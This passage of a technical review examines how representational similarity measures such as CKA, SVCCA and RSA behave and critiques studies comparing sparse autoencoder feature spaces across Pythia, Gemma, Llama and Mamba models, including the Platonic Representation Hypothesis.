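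Procrustes was always close to the best measure, but no measure did well in the last two rows. The 100 models in the third row differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning, yet their accuracy on the misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Some of the apparent oversensitivity to the seed in the layer test was therefore a response to real differences. On image networks, Ding and colleagues couldn't compute projection-weighted CCA because the layers had more dimensions than there were images.

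In 2022, Davari and colleagues took two identical sets of activations and moved a single data point in one of them. Klabunde and colleagues report that this brought CKA down almost to zero, even though the classes stayed as easy to separate as before. Davari's group could also give several layers CKA scores chosen in advance while barely changing how the network behaved.

Moving a single point can sharply lower CKA. Take 1,000 points at distance 1 from their center, spread evenly over 100 dimensions, and move one of them in a copy. If it moves by 30 times its original length, CKA between the original and the copy falls from 1 to about 0.12, and as it moves further, CKA approaches 0.01. CKA falls because the moved point's inner product with itself dominates the copy's Gram matrix. This can't happen in a decoder matrix whose vectors all have length 1, because no row can move that far.

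*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and measures how well the combined network performs. It found CKA harder to interpret because CKA values have no intuitive meaning. A variant of CKA also sometimes gave results very different from stitching.

One defence of CKA is that it was never meant to measure behaviour. After one point has moved far away, the two spaces do have different shapes, and a score of 1 would misrepresent the distances between points. This defence seems right to me for feature spaces, because their shape is what we want to compare.

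 It doesn't answer Ding and colleagues, though, because a score that depends mostly on the strongest directions can miss differences in shape too.

### Biased and unbiased CKA

CKA has a chance level of its own. If one shuffles the rows of Y so that nothing corresponds any more, linear CKA is on average

√(PR_X × PR_Y)/(n − 1)

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula, which statisticians already knew for the RV coefficient. PR is the participation ratio, a space's effective number of dimensions. It equals d if the space varies equally in d directions, and it is close to 1 if one direction dominates. With 3,000 rows and 2,304 equally strong directions, the chance level is 0.77 for both CKA and CCA. If the effective number of dimensions is only 50, CKA's chance level is below 0.02, while CCA's stays at 0.77.

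The bias also affects related spaces. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves this for two random spaces that share part of their signal. With a fixed number of rows, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the spaces get wider, even if the true value is, say, 0.25.

The bias comes mainly from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. In a wide random space, different rows are nearly perpendicular, so most of the Gram matrix is close to zero except for the diagonal, where each row meets itself. Two such matrices look alike even if the spaces have nothing in common. The unbiased version of CKA sets both diagonals to zero, giving matrices K° and L°, and replaces the sum Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ with

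Σ K°ᵢⱼL°ᵢⱼ + (Σ K°ᵢⱼ)(Σ L°ᵢⱼ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) Σ kᵢlᵢ

where kᵢ and lᵢ are the sums of the i-th rows of K° and L°. The added terms do the centering. The two sums in CKA's denominator change in the same way. After shuffling, unbiased CKA averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 for 3,000 rows, so it is sometimes slightly negative.

Too few columns cause the opposite error. Kang and colleagues studied brain recordings, which capture only a small sample of an area's neurons, and showed that CCA and CKA computed on such samples underestimate the similarity of the full populations. With few neurons, the sample's main directions differ from the population's. This problem doesn't arise in a language model's residual stream, because researchers can read every coordinate.

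### Weak points of RSA

RSA's chance level needs no such correction. It stayed near zero at every width in simulations by Gröger and colleagues, because a correlation depends only on how distances vary around their mean. The published criticisms of RSA are about the data instead.

Cui and colleagues argued in 2022 that the structure of the inputs can distort both RSA and CKA, and proposed using regression to remove this effect. If half the inputs are photographs of cats and half are scanned tax forms, almost any two networks will separate the cats from the forms, and their distances between inputs will correlate for that reason alone. Shuffling the rows doesn't expose this, because it also breaks up the groups. In neuroscience, Cai and colleagues (2019) raised a similar concern that RSA may pick up the structure of an experiment's task instead of the brain's representation.

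The distances also aren't independent. A thousand rows give 499,500 distances, and moving one row changes 999 of them. An ordinary significance test would treat them all as independent and find almost any correlation significant. Shuffling whole rows avoids this error.

Scores also depend on which inputs researchers choose. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity scored about the same on every dataset, but pairs in the middle varied considerably. Average scores from RSA and two versions of CKA agreed closely, so the variation isn't specific to one measure. How a model was trained mattered more than its size or architecture. Relative similarities were most consistent across datasets for models trained on images without labels.

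### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Much of the evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many the two sets had in common. Both this overlap and CKA rose with the language model's ability.

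Gröger and colleagues suspected that chance produces part of this rise. More capable models tend to be wider, which raises CKA's chance level. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, so deeper models get more attempts at a high score. Gröger and colleagues correct for both as follows:

1. Compute the score with the rows correctly matched.
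2. Shuffle the rows of one model at least 200 times, and compute the score each time.
3. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
4. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ.

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score remains 1. If the reported score is the best over many layers, each shuffle must be applied to all layers at once, and the best score from each shuffle used for comparison. In a simulation with unrelated random layers, the maximum still grew with depth when each pair of layers was corrected separately. The same caution applies to the random pairings that Lan and colleagues use as a baseline for SAEs if only the best pair of layers is reported.

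Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the language model's ability (they computed the Procrustes figures on a smaller set of pairs):

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| CKA with a nonlinear kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
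| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

SVCCA scores also no longer rose with ability. The models still had something in common, since all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. But global similarity mostly stopped increasing with ability.

Neighbour overlap held up because its chance level doesn't depend on width. If each model's k neighbours were drawn at random from n − 1 candidates, the expected overlap would be k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, for every layer of every model. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other.

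They add that networks don't converge on how near those things are. Their evidence comes from a version of CKA whose kernel is so narrow that it only registers points that are extremely close together. Its raw scores were near 1 but fell to about zero after calibration. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the kernel treats almost every pair of different points as completely dissimilar, which leaves little to compare. With a somewhat wider kernel, significant agreement returned.

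### Ordering the hypotheses by strictness

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued that much of this dispute arises because researchers test claims of different strength. They arranged the possible kinds of agreement in an order, which includes these steps, from loosest to strictest:

- each point has the same nearest neighbours in both spaces
- each point ranks all the others by distance in the same order
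- all distances, between any two points, come in the same order
- all distances are the same up to one overall scale
- all distances are the same

Two spaces that pass one of these tests also pass every looser one. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim of strict similarity, but its main evidence, the overlap of neighbours, comes from a loose test. Analogous feature universality is also a strict claim, because two sets of points with identical distances differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. A perfect RSA score with rank correlation requires all distances to be in the same order, and a perfect linear CKA score requires the distances to be the same up to scale.

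Even the overlap of neighbours depends on the number of images tested. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that it collapses on larger sets and concluded that vision and language models share only coarse structure. Shi, Han and colleagues also saw the median overlap of ten neighbours fall, from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. But the ten nearest of 16,384 images are much closer than the ten nearest of 256, so the larger test compares structure at a finer scale. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images, the overlap was nearly stable. With ten neighbours, the chance level also fell, from about 0.04 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from roughly twice chance to fourteen times chance.

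Shi, Han and colleagues also defend the possibility of global convergence against Gröger and colleagues. When one calibrates the best score over all layers, the threshold follows the layer with the most effective dimensions, which need not be the layer with the best score. If that layer's chance level grows faster than the best score, calibration can remove or even reverse a real rise. They measured how CKA changes with model size in four families of language models:

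| Family | Raw best score | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the layer fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. This is a good reason not to treat the global version as refuted, but it doesn't establish it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three model sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The trends also depend on how the activations are prepared. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values and scale each vector to length 1. In BLOOMZ's middle layers, scaling without clipping changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the neighbour trend from 0.84 to −0.92, so this problem also affects the Aristotelian hypothesis.

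The two papers also disagree about unbiased CKA. Its rise vanished when Gröger and colleagues calibrated it, but Shi, Han and colleagues found that calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06 in each of the four families. This may be because Gröger and colleagues ranked models from several families together, while Shi, Han and colleagues looked for a trend within each family.

Work by Shi, Han and colleagues also supports using CCA, which ignores stretching, in some cases. They studied linear autoencoders, which compress data and rebuild it without any nonlinear step. In theory, two training runs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) find the same subspace but stretch it differently, depending on their random starting weights. In their experiments, none of 48 pairs of such runs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size, although with enough data the runs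 reliably agreed on the subspace. Adding weight decay made them agree on all of these. If stretching can depend on the seed alone, a measure that ignores it is sometimes the right choice. Real networks seem less sensitive to the seed. In image classifiers trained on 250,000 pictures, all 96 pairs of runs without weight decay agreed on neighbours, which the researchers had not predicted.

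## Pythia, Gemma and Llama compared layer by layer

The most extensive comparison of whole SAE feature spaces across language models comes from Lan and colleagues. The first version, published in October 2024 as *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, compared Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B. By May 2025 they had retitled the paper, added Gemma-2-9B, Llama and instruction-tuned models, and narrowed the claim. In the later version they argue that parts of the feature spaces match, many other parts do not, and SAEs do not consistently capture the shared features.

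### From two SAEs to a list of pairs

Activation correlations require both models to process the same tokens, so Lan and colleagues only compare models that share a tokenizer. For the main comparisons they use SAEs that others had already trained, with 32,768 features for each Pythia layer and 16,384 for each Gemma layer. Given one layer from each model, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the same text, usually 22,500 to 30,000 tokens, through both models, and record how strongly every SAE feature is active on every token.
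2. Compute the activation correlation between each feature of one SAE and each feature of the other. For two Pythia layers, this means about a billion correlations. Pair every feature of the smaller model with the feature of the larger model that correlates with it most, and discard pairs with a correlation below 0.1.
3. Look at the five tokens on which each feature is most active. Discard the pair if they include punctuation, a space, a line break or a padding token.
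4. Discard the pair unless the two features have at least one of these top tokens in common.
5. Discard many-to-one pairs, in which several features of the smaller model share a partner.
6. Put the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs into two matrices, in matching rows, and compute SVCCA and RSA.
7. Shuffle the pairing many times and recompute the scores. The similarity counts as significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores reach the real one.

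Filtering removes most features. When layer 3 of Pythia-70m is compared with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, the punctuation filter leaves 8,170 of the 32,768 pairs, and removing the many-to-one pairs leaves 4,796. That is 15% of the features, within the usual range of 10% to 30%.

### Scores across the layers

Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B have an RSA score of 0.195 and an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with an SVCCA score of 0.009 for random pairings. Both layers lie near the middle of their models, which have 26 and 42 layers. Lan and colleagues found that in the smaller models, too, the middle layers of one model were most similar to the middle layers of another. Nearly every pair of layers from Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B scored higher than random pairings at the 1% significance level, but layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B still scored very low. Layer 17 of Gemma-1-2B, the last of its 18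 layers, was most similar to the later layers of Gemma-2-2B. Lan and colleagues left out layer 0 because it never reached significance.

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, applied the same method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with a different rule for avoiding many-to-one pairs. They take the two features with the highest correlation anywhere in the table, pair them, remove both, and repeat. A feature whose favourite partner is already taken therefore gets another one instead of dropping out. They obtained these scores:

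| Layers | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Most middle layers | 0.64 to 0.71 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Early layers | about 0.35 | below 0.08 |

The highest SVCCA score was between layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model. Scores fell again at layer 39 of the 9B model, where SVCCA averaged 0.374. Allowing many-to-one pairs lowered the peaks slightly, to 0.69 for SVCCA and 0.20 for RSA. Random pairings scored between 0.005 and 0.034 on SVCCA.

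The scores of 0.70 and 0.73 are close, which shows that the procedure is repeatable and that the rule for duplicates matters little for these two models. Their agreement adds little independent support for the hypothesis, because Son and colleagues reused the method on models that Lan and colleagues also compared. Any bias in the method would affect both sets of scores.

Son and colleagues go too far in suggesting that researchers could build interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model. The two models' activations differ in width, so a steering vector would at least need a map from one space to the other, which a similarity score doesn't provide.

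### Why the middle layers?

Lan and colleagues suggest that early layers contain too little content to represent shared concepts well, and that late-layer features may be too specific or complex. They note that other researchers have also found the best steering vectors in middle layers, such as those that change how much a model flatters its user.

Early features do have counterparts in other models. After filtering, Son and colleagues found some of the highest average activation correlations between layer 2 of both models, between layer 6 of both, and between layer 22 of the 2B model and layer 39 of the 9B model. Most of these layer pairs are not the ones with the highest SVCCA or RSA scores. Lan and colleagues also found that activation correlation and the similarity of the spaces followed different patterns. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M with a model of another architecture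 in *Towards Universality* and found that the best-matching features are concentrated in the early layers and that correlations fall with depth.

In the early layers, many single features seem to have good partners in the other model, but the partners are not arranged alike. This is the reverse of what analogous feature universality allows for, which is spaces that match even though single features differ. One possible reason is that early features often respond to a single token. A model has to keep the features for "the" and "Tuesday" apart, but the exact angle between them may not matter. Related meanings, such as those of "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", could lead two models to similar angles, and such relations probably matter more in the middle layers. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

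### Related models with high and low scores

A model and its fine-tuned version can be expected to have similar feature spaces, because fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little. At layer 12, Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version have an SVCCA score of 0.84 and an RSA score of 0.25, compared with 0.008 and 0.0004 for random pairings. About half of the pairs remain after filtering, far more than usual.

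Lan and colleagues also compared layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B with the same three layers of its instruction-tuned version, retaining 16% to 34% of the pairs. SVCCA was higher for layers closer together, while RSA was low except between corresponding layers. RSA therefore distinguished corresponding layers from others more sharply, which is an advantage despite its lower scores.

At layer 25, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B scored much lower, at 0.3, and only 7% of the pairs were kept. The two Llama models are successive releases with the same width and depth, whereas Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B differ in both. This result would be surprising if the scores mainly measured how similar two models are.

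The SAEs differ more than the models do, though. The one for Llama 3 has 65,536 features and the one for Llama 3.1 has 32,768, and they use different rules for deciding which features are active. One of the models is instruction-tuned and the other isn't. The comparison also had to use layer 25 of 32, well past the middle, because the library offered only one SAE for Llama 3. Any of these factors could have lowered the score, so the result is weak evidence that the two Llama models differ. It does show how much a comparison can depend on which SAEs are available.

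### What a score of 0.70 measures

The same two spaces look very similar under SVCCA, with a score of 0.70, but only loosely related under RSA, with a score of 0.195. Part of the gap may arise because SVCCA ignores stretching and RSA doesn't, but the scores of the random pairings suggest a bigger reason.

If the rows of two matrices are shuffled, the mean squared canonical correlation is about the number of directions kept divided by the number of rows. The mean correlation, which is the reported score, can't be smaller than this. For Gemma-1-2B and its tuned version, half of the 16,384 features remain, which gives about 8,200 rows. If 1,000 of the model's 2,048 directions were kept, random pairings would score at least 1,000/8,200, or 0.12. The reported random score is 0.008, so at most about 66 directions (0.008 × 8,200) could have been kept.

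Even 66 is probably far too many. The absolute correlation between two unrelated directions with 8,200 entries each averages about 0.8/√8,200, or 0.009, almost exactly the random score. Unless the calculation departs from the standard definition of SVCCA, it seems to have compared only the one or few directions along which each space's decoder vectors vary most. The usual 99% cutoff would keep many more, because an SAE could not rebuild the model's activations if its decoder vectors lay in just a few dimensions.

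On this reading, the score of 0.70 shows that the strongest direction or directions in the two Gemma-2 models match well, but not whether the smaller model's other two thousand or so dimensions match at all. The random score for that comparison is similarly low, at 0.009. Son and colleagues also report similarly low random scores, so the same caution applies to their score of 0.73.

RSA uses every coordinate of every decoder vector, so it is better evidence about the whole of the spaces being compared. But a score of 0.195 is hard to translate into a picture. Suppose that the shortest distances, making up a fraction f of all distances, belong to the same features in both spaces, and that the order is otherwise random. The rank correlation is then

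RSA = 3f(1 − f)

A score of 0.195 corresponds to f = 0.07. This score could result from the two spaces matching only on the shortest 7% of distances, or from a weak match across all distances.

Most distances in a feature space carry little information. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.02, so most features are nearly perpendicular and about equally far apart. RSA ranks all these distances and gives them as much weight as the distances between close neighbours. If the closest 1% of distances matched perfectly and the rest were random, RSA would be only 0.03, even though every feature had the same close neighbours in both spaces. Two models can therefore have a low RSA score and still agree well on the relations people care about most, such as which features are near the feature for January. Counting shared neighbours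 would test this, but neither group reports such a count.

An RSA score of 0.195 for two models of different sizes is better than it looks, given that a model and its own fine-tuned version reach only 0.25. The comparison is rough because it involves different models and layers, but it suggests that separately trained SAEs add differences of their own, which keep RSA low even when the underlying models are similar.

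### How little it takes to be significant

Because random scores are near zero, even a weak relation is statistically significant. If SVCCA compares a single direction per space, a score of 0.05 would be higher than more than 99% of scores from random pairings of 3,500 features. Son and colleagues correctly note that even their weakest alignment, about 0.30, is too strong to be due to chance. However, this only rules out that the paired spaces are completely unrelated, which few people would have expected of two Gemma models.

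Picking the best layers is a smaller problem here than it was for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Lan and colleagues compared 5 layers of Pythia-70m with 11 layers of Pythia-160m, which gives 55 pairs. With this many features, the highest of 55 random scores would still be below 0.1 or so. Picking the best pair can therefore exaggerate the typical similarity of two models, but it can't produce a score like 0.70 by itself. The scores in Son and colleagues' table show the size of this exaggeration, with a peak of about 0.73 but half that in the early layers.

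### What the filters leave out

The most obvious criticism of the comparison is that it filters out features that don't match before measuring how well the rest match. But the filters depend only on when features are active, not on the decoder vectors, so they can't select directly for features that are arranged alike.

Early layers can score low even when many feature pairs pass the filters. Between layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B, 3,829 one-to-one pairs survive, but the similarity score is very low. Replacing layer 2 with layer 14 leaves 3,553 pairs and gives a good score. If the filters alone produced the similarity, both layers should score well.

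After filtering, the scores cover only a small share of the relations between features, because a distance counts only if both of its features survive. In the Pythia example, 15% of the features survive, but only about 2% of the distances do. For the Llama models, about 0.5% of the distances survive. The scores therefore can't show whether the excluded relations are similar.

The features that remain after filtering are probably not typical either. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from its ten strongest examples, and found that simple features have closer counterparts in other models. Features with a correlation near 1 usually fire on a single token, such as a word, a prefix or a digit. More abstract features often have partners with the same theme but a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.8, because the two features respond more strongly to different examples of that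 theme. Requiring a shared top token favours simple features further. For example, two features for sarcasm might be active on the same sentences but peak on different words, so step 4 would discard them.

#### Punctuation

Without the punctuation filter, the scores are much lower. One of the two explanations Lan and colleagues offer is that a token's activation also contains information about the text before it, so a feature that peaks on punctuation may represent something else. A feature that peaks on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may represent names, and one that peaks on the exclamation mark in "that cat ate!" may represent food. Matching by activation correlation could then pair the name feature with the food feature, which would lower the score even if each had a good counterpart in the other model.

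The other explanation is that the text is too short or too uniform to reveal what some features respond to. More varied text might produce better pairings for them. Lan and colleagues found that scores for the Pythia models were similar with 40,000 tokens from either of two collections of web text, and similar again with 90,000 tokens. This shows that the overall results don't depend on one sample, but the researchers did not test whether more text improves the pairing of the punctuation features.

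If either explanation is right, the filter mostly removes pairing errors, and the low unfiltered scores underestimate the similarity of the spaces. If neither is, the filter removes features that really are arranged differently, and the filtered scores overestimate the similarity. Pairing the punctuation features by the whole sentence in which they fire, instead of by single tokens, might help show whether the filter is removing errors or real differences. The filter is also somewhat arbitrary, since it covers commas and hyphens but not colons or brackets.

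#### Many-to-one pairs

Suppose four features form a square in the smaller model and all have the same partner in the larger one. The larger model's matrix then contains the same row four times, so all six distances among these rows are zero. Lan and colleagues compare this to collapsing a ball into a point. They believe the lost information acts as noise, and they found that removing these many-to-one pairs usually raised scores slightly, although it lowered a few. The results were similar whichever model supplied the features that could share a partner.

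Removing the many-to-one pairs had a much larger effect on one cell of the Pythia table, raising the SVCCA score for layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m from 0.03 to 0.35. This cell may also be the source of the paper's example of pairs with a mean activation correlation of 0.6 and an SVCCA score of 0.03.

Noise from duplicates doesn't fully explain the jump. Removing duplicates cut the number of pairs in this cell by 60%, from 7,788 to 3,152. Between layer 5 of Pythia-70m and layer 1 of Pythia-160m, it cut the number by 84%, but Lan and colleagues report no comparable jump there. If duplicates were the only cause, the jump should have been larger there.

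Layer 3 of Pythia-160m seems to be unusual in general. In every comparison, fewer than 8,000 of its pairs pass the punctuation filter, while layer 2 always has more than 12,000. Layer 3 was still an outlier when the researchers used 90,000 tokens, which they suggest may be due to pairing errors. So this layer's SAE may have unusually many features that are hard to pair.

SVCCA also seems to use only a small number of directions. A score that depends on one direction per space can change abruptly. For example, two spaces might share their two strongest directions but rank them in opposite order. Comparing only the strongest direction of each would then give a score near zero. If removing some rows reversed the order in one space, the score would rise sharply, although the spaces had barely changed. This would explain a jump from 0.03 to 0.35 without much noise. Computing the scores with a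 range of cutoffs would show whether this explanation is right.

### Mamba and other architectures

All these comparisons are between Transformers from the same family. Other researchers have compared less similar models, but they scored individual features rather than the arrangement of the decoder vectors.

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Pythia is a Transformer, so it can look back at every earlier token through attention, while Mamba has no attention and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size state. Both models were trained on the same text and use the same tokenizer. The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of each model and ran a million tokens through them. For each Pythia feature, they found the highest activation correlation with any feature in any layer of Mamba.

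A low average could have been due to the SAEs or to the randomness of training, so they repeated the test with a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model, and with a Pythia model trained from another seed. They also ran it on versions of the models with about 2.8 billion parameters:

| Pythia's features compared with those of | Average best correlation, small models | Average best correlation, 2.8B models |
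|---|---|---|
| new SAEs on the same model | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| the same architecture, trained again | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |

For the small models, retraining the SAEs lowers the average best correlation between features from 1 to 0.806. Retraining the language model as well lowers it by a further 0.08, and changing the architecture from Pythia to Mamba by only another 0.04. More than 60% of the features had nearly the same best correlation with Mamba as with the retrained Pythia. Random SAEs would almost never average more than 0.2. This is strong evidence that most of Pythia's SAE features, at least the simpler ones, have counterparts in Mamba.

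Changing the architecture may lower the score by slightly more than 0.04. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia 12, so each feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba but only half as many in the retrained Pythia, and more candidates make a high maximum more likely. The score also depends on the direction of the search. The average is 0.74 when starting from Mamba's features, because a larger share of Mamba's layers have simple features. For RWKV, a third architecture that combines elements of Transformers and recurrent networks, the averages were lower, at 0.61 from Pythia to RWKV and 0.49 in the other direction.

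A feature's closest match in another model also tends to lie at the same relative depth. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia usually has its closest match around layer 8 of Mamba. This agrees with the finding that Gemma's middle layers match the middle layers of the model it is compared with, but here the pattern appears when individual features are matched, without SVCCA or RSA.

The researchers could easily extend this work to whole spaces by putting the decoder vectors into two matrices and computing RSA, since they already have the pairs and both models have 768 dimensions. The high correlations don't predict the RSA result, as the early layers of Gemma show.

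Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report even closer agreement, but on much weaker evidence. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the largest overlap, meaning the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They call a feature aligned if its largest overlap exceeds 0.35, and 12,285 of the 12,288 Mamba features (99.98%) are aligned.

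Nagaraj and colleagues chose this threshold after seeing the data, in which the best overlaps ranged from 0.234 to 0.412. Even the best pair is active together on only 41% of the tokens where either feature is active. They also acknowledge that they have no random baseline. Two unrelated features would reach an overlap of 0.35 by chance if each were active on about 52% of tokens. SAE features are normally active much less often than that, but the researchers count any activity above zero, however weak.

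Nearly all features have about the same, moderate overlap, which is also suspicious. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, more than a quarter of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, while others had no partner with a notable correlation. One possible explanation is that most features of the Mamba SAE are weakly active on much of the text and overlap with the same few very common Pythia features.

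Nagaraj and colleagues also examined one of the three features that failed. It responds to timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while its Pythia counterpart responds only to line breaks after timestamps. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated things. But their Mamba SAE has 12,288 features, compared with 32,768 in their Pythia SAE, and a smaller SAE may have to merge things that a larger one keeps apart. They concede this and present the idea as a hypothesis. They are less careful when they conclude that the models have "virtually identical latent geometries", because overlap doesn't measure geometry.

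### Models of other languages

A more demanding test would compare models with no training text in common. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose to do this with Goldfish, a set of small monolingual models covering 350 languages. The models have the same architecture but different vocabularies, so their features can't be compared token by token. Zhou and Salhan would instead use translations of the same sentences and correlate how active each feature is on each sentence. An algorithm would then find the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total correlation.

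Zhou and Salhan present this as a research plan and give no results. The study would show whether models of related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, share more features than models of unrelated ones, and at which layers. Its score is the average correlation of the paired features, so it wouldn't test whether the feature spaces are arranged alike. To test that, the researchers could also compare the paired features' decoder vectors. Pairing features at the sentence level would remove the need for a shared tokenizer, which has so far limited comparisons of whole spaces to closely related models.

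One of the planned baselines needs changing. It shuffles the order of one model's features before pairing them, but the algorithm finds the best pairing whatever the order, so the score would stay the same. Another baseline, which shuffles the sentences, doesn't have this problem because it breaks the link between translations. It would show how high an average the algorithm can reach by chance.

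Zhou and Salhan expect features for punctuation, numerals and other markers of structure to be the most universal. Lan and colleagues discard some of these features because they pair badly. Both could be right, since a feature for the end of a sentence may be easy to recognise across languages when one compares whole sentences, but hard to tell apart from other features that peak on the same full stop.

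## Groups of features about emotions, time and countries

Two feature spaces that match only loosely overall could still match closely in some regions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues looked for such regions among features that share a topic, such as emotions or countries. They concluded that these groups are more similar across models than groups of features with no common topic.

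### Choosing features by keyword

For each topic, they asked GPT-4 for 50 or 100 single-token keywords and removed by hand the words that often mean something else, such as "even". The emotions list has 49 words, including "joy", "grief", "blush" and "kind", and the countries list has 19. The calendar list is a shorter version of the time list, without words such as "soon" and "after". For each pair of layers, they then proceeded as follows:

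1. In each SAE, select every feature that has a keyword among the five tokens on which it is most active. A keyword inside a longer word doesn't count, so a feature that peaks on "seeking" is not about kings.
2. Pair the selected features of one SAE with those of the other by activation correlation, and keep the one-to-one pairs.
3. Compute SVCCA and RSA from the decoder vectors of these pairs.

Dropping many-to-one pairs made a much larger difference for these groups than for whole feature spaces. Lan and colleagues suggest that duplicates interfere more with the comparison when a group is small.

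Lan and colleagues compare each score with two baselines. One shuffles the pairs within the group 1,000 times. The other draws as many random features from each SAE as the topic group has and pairs them with one another by activation correlation. They report that every group passed the random-group test in every layer, but they give detailed results only for the shuffling test.

### Scores for Pythia and Gemma

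For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, the scores are:

| Group | Pairs | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Month names | 32 | not given | not given | 0.76 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

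Shuffled RSA scores average 0.00, and all the scores in the table are significant at the 5% level. The two measures rank the groups differently. For example, countries have the second-highest SVCCA score but almost the lowest RSA score.

For layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, the SVCCA scores are mostly lower:

| Group | Pairs | SVCCA | p | SVCCA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
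| Calendar | 105 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 51 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| People and roles | 36 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 35 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The countries group fails the test because about 7% of its shuffled scores were as high as the real one. The nature group passes with a lower score because it has more than twice as many pairs, so high scores are less likely to occur by chance.

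### How many directions SVCCA compares

These groups have 21 to 228 features in spaces of 512 to 2,304 dimensions, so CCA on all directions would give every group a perfect score, no matter how the features were paired. The usual SVCCA cutoff, which keeps 99% of the variance, would hardly help. For example, 24 vectors span at most 23 dimensions after their mean is subtracted. If the vectors are spread fairly evenly, the cutoff keeps 22 or 23 of these, and even shuffled pairs would score above 0.95.

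The shuffled emotions pairs score 0.15, so Lan and colleagues must have kept far fewer directions. They don't state the number, but the chance score for k directions and n pairs is k/(n − 1), which limits k here as it did for whole spaces. For the emotions group, k can be at most 0.15 × 23 = 3.45, so they kept at most three directions.

A closer estimate is possible. With one direction per space, SVCCA is the absolute correlation between the features' positions along the strongest direction of each space. If these positions are roughly bell-shaped, shuffled pairs score √(2/(π(n − 1))) on average, or about 0.80/√(n − 1). With two directions, the average rises to about 1.15/√(n − 1). The Pythia scores fit one direction:

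| Pairs | Reported shuffled mean | Expected with one direction | Expected with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 228 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 126 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 46 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
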